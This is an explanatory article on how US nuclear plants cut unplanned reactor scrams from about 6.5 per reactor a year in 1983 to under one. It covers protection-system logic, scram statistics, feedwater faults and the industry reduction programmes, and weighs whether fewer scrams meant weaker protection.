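# How nuclear power plants reduced unplanned reactor scrams, and what happened to protection

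## What is a scram, and why is a needless one a safety problem?

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by driving or dropping control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Protection equipment can start a scram automatically, or an operator can start one by hand (a manual scram). An unplanned scram is one that was not part of a planned test or shutdown. According to *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the staff who keep the count decide whether a scram was unplanned by considering whether the reactor was sustaining a chain reaction at the time, whether the plant had planned the shutdown, and whether a degraded condition prompted it. These points are not always clear from the plants' own reports.

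The average US reactor had six or more unplanned scrams a year in the early 1980s and now has fewer than one. A plant can lower its count by removing the faults that upset the reactor. It can also do so by making the shutdown system less ready to act, which would leave the public less protected. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what happens in a scram and what triggers one.

A few organizations come up throughout this history. The NRC, which began work in 1975, licenses and inspects US civilian reactors. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to set operating standards and evaluate plants. The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC) represented the utilities before the NRC from 1987. In 1994 it merged with other groups into the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.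 The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, runs peer reviews and collects performance figures for operators worldwide.

### From the sensor to the falling rods

About two-thirds of US reactors are pressurized water reactors. In these reactors, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling, then through steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The reactor protection system consists of the sensors, logic and breakers that detect an unsafe condition and release the control rods. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a 2009 training text, traces a trip signal through one common design, using the pressure of the reactor's cooling water as an example.

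That pressure is normally about 2,235 pounds per square inch. Four channels measure it, each with its own sensor, wiring and power source. Each channel signals a trip when its measurement reaches a value called the setpoint, which here is 2,385. If the pressure rises and one channel reaches the setpoint, an electronic switch in that channel turns off and the switch's output voltage falls to zero. The reactor keeps running because the voting logic for this trip is two out of four, which means a second channel must also signal a trip. Two separate sets of logic circuits, called trains, each receive the signals from all four channels, and either train alone can complete the trip.

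Once a second channel trips, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds a reactor trip breaker closed, and a spring opens the breaker. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the rod drive mechanisms, so opening either one cuts the power, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight. A typical Westinghouse plant has 40 to 60 rod assemblies, according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*. The same document describes a second coil on each breaker, which opens the breaker when it receives current.

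This path needs electricity to prevent a scram, so a loss of input power pushes the system toward shutdown. The NRC manual calls such a loss the most likely way for the system to fail. Operators also have two manual trip switches that do not depend on the automatic circuits.

Some conditions trigger a milder response first. An older edition of NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes two trips based on the temperature rise across the core. Shortly before the temperature rise reaches either trip's limit, the equipment blocks control rod withdrawal and begins a runback, an automatic, controlled cut in power that can avoid a scram.

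### The heat that remains

Inserting the rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. This heat is roughly 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and between 1 and 2 percent an hour later, enough to melt the core if nothing carries it away.

The open trip breakers also send a signal that trips the turbine, and the steam that was driving it goes through dump valves instead. When the reactor coolant cools below 564°F, another signal closes the main feedwater valves. A smaller system, auxiliary feedwater, then normally supplies water to the steam generators. NRC's *Auxiliary Feedwater System* describes its purpose as keeping enough water in them to remove decay heat. Idaho National Laboratory's *Auxiliary Feedwater Reliability Study* puts its capacity at most plants below 5 percent of the rated steam flow, far too little for a reactor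 at power. Auxiliary feedwater and the steam dumps bring the coolant down to about 350°F, and a separate residual heat removal system, according to the NRC, then cools it below 200°F.

Much of the risk in a scram comes from having to cool the core afterward. Stopping the chain reaction takes only gravity and a loss of current, but cooling the core requires pumps to start, valves to move and power supplies to keep working.

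Boiling water reactors, the other US type, boil water in the reactor vessel and send the steam straight to the turbine, so they have no steam generators and feedwater returns to the vessel. Their control rods enter from below, against gravity. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, Lochbaum's 2018 commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that hydraulic pistons drive the rods, with water pushing on one side of each piston and leaving from the other. The water leaving the pistons for half the rods goes into the same discharge volume, so one blockage can impede many rods at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several redundant parts together, and it is the accepted explanation for a failure at Browns Ferry in 1980.

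### Two errors that pull against each other

A protection system can trip the reactor when no plant condition calls for it, or fail to trip it when one does. When a disturbance calls for a scram and none occurs, the event is a failure to scram, which the industry calls an "anticipated transient without scram," or ATWS.

The same design choices affect both needless scrams and failures to scram. If engineers move a setpoint closer to the normal operating value, a real excursion trips the reactor sooner, but a harmless fluctuation or a drifting instrument is also more likely to trip it. If they require more channels to agree, one bad instrument can no longer shut the plant down, but fewer failed channels can block a needed shutdown.

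Testing involves a similar trade-off. Unlike a false trip, which is obvious at once, a breaker that will not open can go unnoticed for months. Plants therefore run surveillance tests, which periodically check that safety equipment still works. But when a technician places one of four channels in the tripped state, a trip signal from any one of the other three is enough to scram the reactor.

NRC's *Issue 115* describes a 1980s case in which a change to make reactor trips more reliable might also have caused more needless ones. In the Westinghouse solid-state protection system, a circuit card in each train supplies the current that holds the trip breaker closed. Five of these cards had failed in an estimated 90 reactor-years of operation. NRC staff considered adding a second, different device to do the same job. They estimated that this would cut the chance of an electrical failure in the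 protection system from about 3.7 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000 each time the reactor needed to trip. They noted that it might also cause more spurious trips, but left the cost of those trips out of their estimate.

Westinghouse traced the five failures to technicians who had accidentally shorted the breaker coil during maintenance or testing. Its remedy was to add a fuse link to the card. A short now opens the link, which sends a trip signal to the breaker until someone replaces the card. A fault that could have kept the breaker closed therefore opens it instead. This causes a scram the plant did not need, but the fault cannot go unnoticed.

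Reducing one of the two errors does not always increase the other. A more accurate sensor can reduce both. Below about 10 percent power, the Westinghouse system automatically blocks several trips that the plant does not need in that condition, including the one for low coolant pressure, and restores them as power rises. The NRC manual lists preventing inadvertent trips as a reason for such blocks.

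### Spurious scrams and avoidable scrams

People often speak of "unnecessary" scrams as if they were all alike. They come in two kinds with very different remedies.

A spurious scram is one that no plant condition required. For example, one pressure channel may have failed in the tripped state without anyone noticing. When a technician begins a routine test on another channel, the logic receives two trip signals and the rods fall, even though the pressure has not changed.

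An avoidable scram is a response to a real disturbance that better equipment or better work would have prevented. For example, a control card fails and a feedwater valve closes. The water level in a steam generator drops, and the protection system trips the reactor on low level. The level reading and the trip are both correct, and the fault is in the feedwater system.

The origin of a fault does not always show whether a scram was spurious or avoidable. If a bad sensor in the turbine's protection equipment shuts the turbine down, the signal was false but the reactor has really lost its load, so the scram that follows is avoidable rather than spurious. A real disturbance also does not always mean that the core was close to harm. Some trips exist mainly to protect equipment, and the reactor trip that follows a turbine shutdown is designed to act before pressure and temperature surge.

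In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) reviewed the 383 US scrams between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. Feedwater control systems caused 26 of these. The reactor protection system itself caused 16, the overwhelming majority during maintenance or testing, and five of the 16 involved an unnoticed tripped channel like the one in the example above. The 96 may not include every avoidable scram, because the search covered only cases where work on a control system caused the scram, where operators took manual control and lost it, or where an automatic system failed but enough equipment remained that the plant might have stayed online. It would exclude a scram caused by a worn-out pump that left the plant no way to keep running. On this count, only about 4 percent of the 383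 scrams began in the protection system.

A plant can reduce spurious scrams only by changing the protection system or the way people work on it, and any such change could weaken its ability to shut down the reactor. It can reduce avoidable scrams without changing the protection system, for example by fixing a faulty feedwater valve. A falling scram count is therefore weak evidence about safety unless we know which kind of scram decreased.

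### Why a scram adds risk

The most obvious effect of a needless scram is lost output. Quinn and colleagues estimate the downtime after a trip at roughly two days, which for a 1,000-megawatt unit means losing about 48,000 megawatt-hours. If lost output were the only harm, the safe policy would be to accept any number of false trips to avoid ever missing a real one.

But a scram also disrupts a plant that was running steadily. Within seconds, the turbine shuts down, the steam takes a new path, and backup cooling may have to start. Operators have to confirm that all this has worked, which leaves them less attention for anything else that is going wrong. Risk analysts therefore treat a scram as an initiating event. *Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators* (2007), an NRC manual chapter, describes initiating events as those that upset plant stability and challenge critical safety functions.

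Initiating events feed into the main yardstick of reactor risk, the core damage frequency: the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged. In outline, analysts calculate it as

core damage frequency = sum, over all initiating events, of (events per year × chance that the event leads to core damage).

The second factor depends on the systems that have to work after a scram, such as auxiliary feedwater and emergency power, and it is very small for an ordinary scram. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events Study 2002 Update Reference Material* (2003), most reactor trips are expected to involve no further loss of a safety-related function. The dangerous cases combine several failures, such as when feedwater fails, the reactor and turbine trip, and the plant then loses its connection to the grid. A spurious scram lacks the initial fault, so it is milder than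 many avoidable scrams, but later failures can still make it dangerous.

NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how staff used plant risk models to find the scram rates at which core damage frequency would rise by given amounts. A rise of 1 in 100,000 per year corresponded to about six scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which is roughly a year's operation. Critical hours are those during which the reactor sustains a chain reaction. A rise of 1 in 10,000 per year corresponded to 25 scrams. As a crude average, each extra scram therefore adds a few chances in a million of core damage, though the effect varies considerably between plants.

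How much scrams add to risk depends partly on reactor type. Stetson, Gallagher and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis of Reactor Trips Originating in Balance of Plant Systems*, studied trips that began outside the reactor systems, mostly in feedwater and turbine equipment. In boiling water reactors, the estimated frequency of core melt was 2 to 4 times as high with poor performance on such trips as with good performance, but in pressurized water reactors it was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high. They also examined 35 events from 1984 to 1986 in which the estimated chance of severe core damage, given what had already happened, was at least 1 in 10,000. Twenty-three had begun outside the reactor systems, about the same share as for reactor trips in general, so trips that began there were evidently no less serious than others. These are model estimates from a period when scrams were far more common.

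Fewer disturbances also mean fewer chances for a failure to scram. The expected rate of such failures is the number of real disturbances a year that require a scram, multiplied by the chance that the protection system fails on each. In the 1980s, the NRC estimated that chance at 3.7 in 100,000 for electrical failures. At that rate, six disturbances a year give one failure to scram in about 4,500 reactor-years, while one disturbance a year gives one in about 27,000. That gain disappears if the protection system becomes six times as likely to fail.

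A failure of the protection system would be much more serious than the usual risk figures suggest. According to the NRC manual, such failures contributed 6.3 percent of the estimated core damage risk at the Surry plant in Virginia and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah in Tennessee. These shares are small only because the system so rarely fails. The manual also gives each plant a "risk achievement factor," the multiple by which core damage frequency would rise if the system were certain to fail. The factor was 1,300 for Surry and 450 for Sequoyah.

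## How often did reactors scram, and what set them off?

US plants had 499 unplanned scrams in 1983, an average of 6.5 for each of the 77 reactors counted, according to *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*, an internal NRC report (Eisenhut, 1984). Protection equipment started 87 percent of them automatically, and operators started the rest. The number varied widely between reactors. San Onofre 3 in California had 21 scrams, although it was critical for only a fifth of the year. Three reactors had none, but two of those ran for less than 16 percent of the year.

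Federal records of scrams before 1978 are incomplete because plants did not have to report every scram to the NRC until that year, according to *Component Failures That Lead to Reactor Scrams*, a 1979 study of 35 reactors by Burns, Wilson and Lim.

The trend in the 1980s depended on which scrams were counted. In 1984 the trade publication *Inside NRC* presented NRC data as showing that scrams had increased in 1983, just after INPO had reported a decrease. INPO asked the NRC to correct the record. The NRC replied that its figure of 6.5 scrams per reactor included automatic and manual scrams at all power levels, whereas INPO had counted only automatic scrams at operating power. When NRC staff counted INPO's way, they also got 4.3 per reactor, a rate that appeared to have fallen since 1980–82.

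The scram rate kept falling. *Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips* (Heltemes, 1985) counted 494 scrams in 1984, a year when the fleet grew and the rate fell 9 percent. In a September 1989 letter, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that automatic scrams per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988, and that INPO expected fewer than two per reactor in 1989. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) passed the letter to the NRC's commissioners. Pate explained that INPO published no figures for manual scrams because it feared a public count would make operators hesitate to start one.

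NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) gives a yearly series that includes both kinds. The total fell from 285 in 1988 to 80 in 1998 and was 92 in 2000. It then stopped improving for about a decade, staying between 59 and 77 every year from 2005 to 2015, before dropping to 38 in 2017 and ending at 48 in 2019. The figures in Nuclear News' *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* (2013) match this series in every year from 2001 to 2012. Both sets come from the industry, so the match shows only that the numbers were copied correctly.

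NRC data provide a better check. The agency's public dashboard covers scrams since 2011, including those at reactors that have since closed. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a daily tally built on NRC data, lists 69 scrams for 2013, the same number as the industry series. It shows an average of 41 a year from 2021 to 2025. By November 10, 2026, it had logged 19 scrams for that year, a pace of about 22 for the full year.

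The table turns these totals into rates. The reactor numbers after 1983 are approximate.

| Period | Unplanned scrams a year | Reactors | Scrams per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 499 | 77 | 6.5 |
| 1988 | 285 | 109 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 92 | 104 | 0.9 |
| 2019 | 48 | 96 | 0.5 |
| 2021–2025 (average) | 41 | 93 | 0.44 |
| 2026 (at the pace to November 10) | 22 | 94 | 0.23 |

The five-year average scram rate is about one-fifteenth of the 1983 rate. A typical reactor now goes more than two years between scrams. The 2026 figure alone would imply an interval twice as long, but with so few events in a single year, that could easily be luck.

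Over the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power after a scram, according to NukeWorker. That is much longer than the two days of downtime that Quinn and colleagues assumed, though a few long repairs can raise such an average.

### Is the comparison with 1983 fair?

The sources do not all count the same events. Heltemes counted a trip only if control rods moved, while other NRC-sponsored work in the 1980s counted any actuation of the protection system. The count on the dashboard, a tool for learning from operating experience, can differ from the NRC's official indicator. These discrepancies are small compared with a fifteenfold fall, but four other differences could matter more.

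About 1.5 of the 6.5 scrams per reactor in 1983 happened below 15 percent power. Eisenhut thought this was partly because plants are difficult to control during startup. A count that leaves out these low-power scrams starts from a lower base. The rate has still fallen about tenfold on the strictest comparison, which counts only automatic scrams above 15 percent power in 1983 (4.3 per reactor) but all scrams today.

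Counting only automatic scrams overstates the decline in scrams. Of the 779 scrams NukeWorker has logged since January 2011, 464 (60 percent) were automatic, compared with 87 percent in 1983. If that share holds for recent years, automatic scrams fell from 5.6 per reactor to about 0.26, a factor of more than 20, while manual scrams fell from 0.9 to about 0.18, a factor of five.

Some of the decline since 1983 also came from reactors getting past their early problems. Many reactors were new that year, and those with less than three years of commercial operation averaged 13 scrams. The United States has opened only a handful of reactors since the mid-1990s, so few are now in that early period. When Eisenhut excluded the outlying plants, nearly all of them very new, the 1983 average dropped from 6.5 to 5.4. Measured from 5.4, the rate has fallen about twelvefold.

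Plants past their first year also improved. Stetson and colleagues followed 76 reactors licensed before 1983 and found that scrams originating outside the reactor systems fell from 2.8 per reactor in 1984 to 1.6 in 1988. The reactors' increasing age may explain part of that decline, but a drop of more than 40 percent in four years at established plants suggests that something else also changed.

The last difference, in how much of the year reactors run, makes yearly counts understate the improvement, because a reactor that runs longer has more time in which to scram. Reactors in 1983 were critical for an average of 65 percent of the year. For 2018, NEI gives a capacity factor of 93.4 percent, meaning that plants produced that share of their maximum possible output. The 1983 average works out at about 7.9 scrams per 7,000 critical hours. If reactors are now critical about 93 percent of the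 time, the recent average is just under 0.4, or one-twentieth as many.

In 1983, the average reactor exceeded the lower of the NRC's two risk-based scram rates, which is about six scrams per 7,000 critical hours, but today's average is far below that rate.

Longer runs probably reduce scrams by themselves, because a plant that shuts down less often also starts up less often, and 16 percent of the scrams in 1983 occurred below 5 percent power. Avoiding a scram also avoids the restart that would follow, during which the plant might scram again.

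### Feedwater, turbines and many small faults

NRC contractors estimated that about 70 percent of reactor trips in 1984 and 1985 started in ordinary power-station equipment outside the reactor and its safety systems. Engineers call this equipment the balance of plant. It includes the turbine and generator, the condenser that turns used steam back into water, the pumps and valves that return this water to the steam generators or reactor, and the supporting electrical and air systems.

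Stetson and colleagues sorted 1,405 scrams caused by balance-of-plant faults from 1984 to 1988. The feedwater system and the condensate system that supplies it accounted for 40 percent, the turbine and generator for about 30 percent, alternating-current power for 12 percent, and the main steam system for 6.5 percent. If balance-of-plant faults caused 70 percent of all scrams throughout the period, feedwater and condensate faults caused more than a quarter of all scrams.

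Feedwater problems are a likely cause of scrams because the flow has to match the steam leaving. Too little water leads to a trip on low level, and too much can shut down the turbine. Matching the flow is hardest at low power, when operators often control the valves by hand. Denton (1985), in *Program Plan for NEA Symposium on Reducing Reactor Scram Frequencies*, observed that errors in manual control, or in the switch from manual to automatic, caused a large share of the trips that began on the steam side of pressurized water reactors.

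The contractors' data on power levels fit this account. Nearly 30 percent of the balance-of-plant trips happened below 25 percent power, where feedwater problems were the main cause. About half happened above 75 percent power, where turbine and generator problems were the main cause. In both the feedwater and turbine systems, the control equipment misled people or failed more often than the heavy machinery did. Feedwater and turbine controls together caused about 40 percent of all balance-of-plant trips.

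Most trips came from a very large number of components, each responsible for a tiny share, so a plant could not fix the problem by replacing one bad part. Much of this equipment also had no backup, because designers had not treated it as safety equipment. About 70 percent of the trips each resulted from a single event. Another 27 percent required one additional fault or condition, and 3 percent required two.

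In *Trend and pattern analysis of failures of main feedwater system components*, Gentillon, Meachum and Brady studied failure records for 222 feedwater valves and 50 turbine-driven feedwater pumps. Differences between plants affected performance more than any attribute of the parts, including who made them. They traced valve failures to vibration, poor maintenance, and dirt or moisture in the compressed air that moves the valves. Pump failures were usually caused by water in the oil systems or contaminated oil.

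*Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 conference paper, reached a similar result for scrams as a whole. Feedwater, condensate and turbine-generator problems were the most frequent causes, but electrical and protection-system faults were also significant. Plants of similar design and age had very different scram rates, which suggested that the poor performers could improve with much the same equipment.

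### People and testing

Estimates of the share of scrams caused by people depend on how analysts classify scrams that involved both human activity and faulty equipment. Eisenhut attributed 40 percent of the 1983 scrams solely to equipment malfunctions and 47 percent to human activities such as testing or maintenance. Many scrams in the second group also involved faulty equipment, so the 47 percent does not measure human error alone. The remaining 13 percent were manual scrams, which the study did not break down by cause. For balance-of-plant trips alone, Stetson and colleagues attributed 31 percent to human-related causes and 47 percent to component failures.

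Control-room mistakes accounted for only some of the scrams caused by people. In the balance of plant, 40 percent of human-related trips happened during operations, 40 percent during maintenance and 14 percent during surveillance tests. Heltemes found that people without an operator's license initiated about half of the human-error scrams above 15 percent power. Many of these scrams would therefore still have happened if the operators had been retrained.

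### How many were spurious, and how many avoidable?

The 1983 data allow an estimate of the spurious share. Eisenhut judged that 18 percent of the equipment-caused scrams came from unidentified electrical problems rather than a real challenge to the protection system. Among the scrams that involved personnel, 27 percent came from false signals that people had created during testing, maintenance or troubleshooting. If none of the manual scrams was spurious, the total is

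0.40 × 0.18 + 0.47 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20.

About a fifth of all scrams, or 1.3 per reactor per year, were spurious, and people working on the plant caused nearly two-thirds of these. The estimate does not count scrams that followed a false turbine trip as spurious. It is based on brief event reports, so the true share could be considerably different.

This fifth can't be compared with the 4 percent that Quinn and colleagues traced to the protection system for 2007–2012, because their search was narrower.

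The avoidable share is harder to establish, because analysts in 1983 could not know which faults plants would learn to prevent, but later scram rates allow an estimate. Eliminating only the spurious scrams in 1983 would have lowered the rate from 6.5 to 5.2. The rate has since fallen to about 0.44, so at least 4.8 of the 6.5 scrams, or nearly three-quarters, were responses to real disturbances of a kind that no longer leads to a scram. Even if 40 percent of the 1983 scrams were spurious, that share would still be more than half.

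Not all of those scrams were strictly avoidable. Some disappeared as new plants matured, and others may have disappeared because the protection system no longer trips on the same disturbance. We can't separate these cases using the totals, but the totals do show that removing false trips could have produced only a small part of the decline.

### Lower rates abroad

Heltemes and NRC staff collected trip rates from France, Japan, West Germany and Sweden and found that the averages appeared to be lower than those of US reactors of both types. They thought only rough comparisons were possible because the foreign data were old and poorly documented.

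The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, organized a symposium on scrams in Tokyo in April 1986. NRC officials backed the plan enthusiastically. In comments on the draft questionnaire for participating countries, Denton asked that they separate errors in the protection equipment from real disturbances and report rates both per calendar year and per 1,000 critical hours. He wanted to count errors during tests of the trip breakers but not planned trips, because some boiling water reactors use a trip from low power as part of a normal shutdown. Counting these trips could make a country look worse merely because of how its operators turned reactors off.

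The symposium helped bring foreign experience into US work. Stetson and colleagues, for instance, used its proceedings as a source on scram reduction programs abroad. The symposium also led to regular international statistics. NEA's *Statistical data on reactor scrams* (1995) gives 1993 averages per reactor and per 1,000 critical hours with the turbine on line, a measure that leaves out many startup scrams.

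In 2019 INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told a US Senate committee that the American industry was the best-performing in the world by WANO's standards, in testimony quoted by NEI. He based this on a WANO index that combines 12 measures of safety and reliability. Unplanned scrams are one of those measures, so a country could lead the index without having the lowest scram rate.

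## How did plants remove the faults that led to scrams?

Most scrams in 1983 were responses to real disturbances, so plants could prevent them without altering the protection system. The industry's joint effort began in 1985, when a NUMARC initiative committed every US nuclear utility to adopt policies and practices to reduce unplanned scrams, according to the 1989 conference paper *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*.

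At the 1986 Tokyo symposium, Denton recommended that reactors average no more than two scrams a year during power operation by 1990. INPO's goal for 1990 was 1.5 automatic scrams per reactor. Some foreign plants had already reached such rates. Stetson and colleagues cite 0 to 1.5 unplanned scrams a year for large Japanese pressurized water reactors in the early 1980s and 0.45 to 1.4 for German ones, though the two countries counted scrams differently.

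### The industry's programs

INPO sent teams to US plants that had few scrams, to learn what they did differently. The teams looked at operations, maintenance, training and equipment, and according to *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* they compiled more than 100 design changes and working techniques. Most of the design changes were meant to make feedwater, turbine-generator and electrical systems more reliable. The list gave poor performers specific things to try, but it couldn't show which items mattered, because it was drawn only from good plants and poor plants may have done many of the same things.

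The utilities also worked through owners' groups, each for companies that run one manufacturer's reactors. Plants of the same make tend to share faults. The boiling water reactor owners set up a Scram Frequency Reduction Committee to carry out the NUMARC commitment. The committee first held meetings where utilities exchanged operating experience, and in 1986 it added system design studies and maintenance workshops.

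The Westinghouse owners started their Trip Reduction and Assessment Program in June 1985. *Westinghouse owner's group trip reduction accomplishments* describes a working group that looked for remedies many plants could use, for both economic and safety reasons. According to *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors*, the owners reviewed trips from 1979 to 1985 and linked about 40 percent of the automatic ones to feedwater.

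The Westinghouse program first tried to widen the gap between the normal water level and the trip limits, which meant changing the trip functions themselves. It then tried to help operators with simpler procedures, more training and better displays. Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012), in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control*, explain that this had limited effect because the results still depended on each crew's skill. The program therefore moved on to the automatic controls.

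Owners of Babcock and Wilcox (B&W) plants were under more pressure from the regulator. In a letter to the NRC, the B&W Owners Group (1986) said its program responded to concerns about how often these plants scrammed and how complicated the disturbances became. The group planned to study six years of operating records from all its plants, interview operators and maintenance workers, and review individual systems.

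One of its recommendations concerned the integrated control system, which coordinates the reactor, feedwater and turbine at these plants. Power failures in that system had caused serious disturbances at Crystal River in Florida in 1980 and at Rancho Seco in California in 1985. The owners recommended that a plant go to a known safe state whenever the system lost power. In NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group Plant Reassessment* (1988), the staff expected this change to prevent similar events and the program as a whole to reduce the number and complexity of scrams. They also criticized the owners for not using specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The staff suggested the owners re-examine their findings with this in mind, but the owners thought another review unnecessary.

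*Babcock and Wilcox Owners' Group program* reports that the group's plants averaged 4.5 scrams in 1985, slightly above the industry's 4.3, and stayed below the industry average from 1986 on. It credits analyzing and peer reviewing every scram, close attention from executives, and prompt action on recommendations. The data that Stetson and colleagues collected suggest a smaller effect. Established Babcock and Wilcox reactors had 3.1 balance-of-plant scrams per critical year (a year's worth of critical hours) in 1984, 7.1 in 1985, and 3.1 in 1986, so much of the improvement was a recovery from one bad year. By 1988 their rate was 2.2, close to the average of 2.3 for established reactors of all makes.

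### Finding faults before and after a scram

Several of these programs relied on root-cause analysis, in which investigators keep asking why an event happened until they find a cause whose correction would also prevent similar events. Investigators had better information from 1984, when new rules required plants to describe scrams in their event reports to the NRC. *Scram reduction as a means of availability improvement*, a 1985 study from the engineering company Stone and Webster, used these reports to look for faults in feedwater design and procedures.

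After a 2009 scram at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, one of the cases Quinn and colleagues reviewed, investigators looked beyond the immediate error. A revised test procedure had taken a recorder out of service and interrupted a control loop. Correcting the procedure would have fixed only that error. The investigators also found that the plant reviewed wiring changes in test procedures less strictly than those in maintenance work, and that engineers who modified equipment did not have to consider how technicians would test it while the reactor was running. Either weakness could have led to a scram involving another system.

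Investigators can also miss a cause if they stop at the event that set off the scram. Stetson and colleagues found that in most balance-of-plant scrams with more than one cause, a defect was already present and became apparent only when related equipment had to operate.

Plants could also look for weak points before anything failed. *Guardian*, a personal-computer program that General Electric presented in 1987, listed a plant's single failure points, the components whose failure alone could cause a scram. The list changed from day to day with the tests and repairs under way. For example, while a technician has one of four pressure channels tripped, each of the other three is a single failure point. A supervisor who knows this can postpone other work on them.

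Once a plant knows its single failure points, it can replace those parts before they wear out. Thomas and colleagues consider this useful but limited, because older analog controllers consist of modules in series, and any one module's failure disables the whole controller. If a controller has ten modules and each fails once in 50 years on average, the controller fails about once in five years. If early replacement halves every module's failure rate, the controller still fails about once in ten years.

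Tests and repairs could also cause scrams. Of the 96 scrams that Quinn and colleagues judged potentially preventable, 45 involved maintenance or testing. In one common error, a technician working on one channel of the protection system mistakenly worked on a second as well. Quinn and colleagues suggest software that controls which channels people may take out of service, with interlocks that prevent work on two at once. They also suggest automatic checks to detect channels that had already failed.

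Plants had reduced such errors long before software of this kind was available. Between 1987 and 1988, maintenance errors that contributed to balance-of-plant scrams fell from 57 to 26, and surveillance-test errors fell from 22 to 10. A single year's change could be partly chance, but both 1988 figures were also lower than in 1984, when there were fewer reactors.

### How a feedwater fault becomes a scram

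Feedwater was the largest source of scrams, and it is hard to control even when nothing has failed. When cold feedwater enters a steam generator, it cools the mixture of water and steam inside, which contracts. The measured level therefore falls at first, even though the steam generator now holds more water. Engineers call this "shrink," and the opposite effect, when feedwater flow decreases, "swell." Thomas and colleagues compare the effect to a car that veers right for a moment when the driver steers left.

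When an operator adds water to correct a low level, the level first drops further. This effect, called shrink, is worst at low power, when the feedwater is coldest. If the operator responds by adding still more water, the level may fall to the trip limit. If it does not, the extra water can later raise the level enough to shut down the turbine.

At high power, an automatic controller can avoid much of this trouble by using measurements of water level, steam flow and feedwater flow. If more steam leaves than water enters, the controller can open the feedwater valve without waiting for the level to respond. But the flow meters work by measuring a pressure drop, which varies with the square of the flow. At 15 percent of full flow, the pressure drop is only about 2 percent of its full value (0.15² ≈ 0.02), and noise makes the reading unreliable, so operators of older plants often had to control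 the valves by hand at low power.

At full power, a failed electronic part in a controller can start to close a feedwater valve. Operators may then take manual control, but shrink makes it hard to judge how much water to add. If they do not restore the flow in time, the reactor trips on low water level.

Quinn and colleagues traced 26 scrams to feedwater controls, 22 of which resulted from an electronic failure. In 16 of the 26, operators were already controlling feedwater by hand or tried to. The review left out events in which operators prevented a scram, so these cases don't show that manual control usually fails.

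Losing a pump can lead to the same result. In December 2009, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 was running near full power when operators shut down one of its two main feedwater pumps because a bearing was overheating. They began to reduce power so that the remaining pump could keep up, but their procedure limited how fast they could do it. The pump system also delivered less water than engineers had estimated when they programmed the plant's training simulator. The operators scrammed the reactor when the water level in one steam generator had fallen to about 27 percent.

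Operators can have very little time to act. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2010, operators were inserting control rods by hand to reduce the reactor's power to a level the auxiliary feedwater system could handle. The supervisor saw that they would not finish in time and ordered a manual scram, but the reactor tripped automatically on low water level one second before the operators could carry out the order.

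### Redundant controls, better valves and runback

A second controller prevents many of these scrams if it takes over as soon as the first one fails. In the earlier example, each controller failed 0.2 times a year. If a repair takes one week, the chance that the second fails while the first is out of service gives a rate of about

2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/52 ≈ 0.0015 double failures a year,

or one in about 650 years. The factor of two is there because either controller can fail first. This is a far larger gain than early replacement offered. It assumes, however, that the controllers fail independently and that the switchover works. A shared power supply or software fault could disable both.

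Plants began to install digital feedwater controls in the late 1980s and early 1990s. These controls tolerated more faults and could switch automatically between low-power and high-power operation, and between the small valves used at low flow and the main valves, so operators no longer had to do this by hand. Later systems could also compare redundant sensors, reject a bad reading and continue in a different automatic mode after a failure. Engineers still have to balance speed against stability, because a controller that reacts quickly to a lost pump may make the water level oscillate during normal running. Thomas and colleagues recommend testing each new controller against a computer model of the plant before installing it.

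The valves needed work too. Most feedwater control valves use compressed air, so they need an air supply, a pressure regulator and a device that converts an electrical signal into air pressure. Faults in these parts caused eight of the ten valve-related scrams that Quinn and colleagues identified. They suggest replacing the air equipment with an electric positioner that has redundant power and controls. A plant could instead add a second set of air equipment that takes over if the pressure does not match the signal.

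Extra pumping capacity helped only modestly. Stetson and colleagues found that plants able to supply full feedwater flow with one pump out of service averaged 1.4 feedwater scrams per critical year, compared with 1.9 at the plants with the least spare capacity. The difference between pump types was larger, with 1.1 feedwater scrams at plants with electric pumps and 2.3 at plants with steam-driven ones. Plants with electric pumps also had fewer scrams from equipment unrelated to feedwater, so pump type probably explains only part of the gap.

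When a plant loses a feedwater pump, an automatic runback can reduce power to a level that the remaining feedwater can support. In a pressurized water reactor, the control system lowers the turbine's output, which reduces the demand for steam. In a boiling water reactor, it slows the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces reactor power directly. Some plants built by Combustion Engineering, another US manufacturer, can drop a selected group of control rods to cut power quickly without a full scram. At Arkansas, operators were trying to make a similar reduction by hand.

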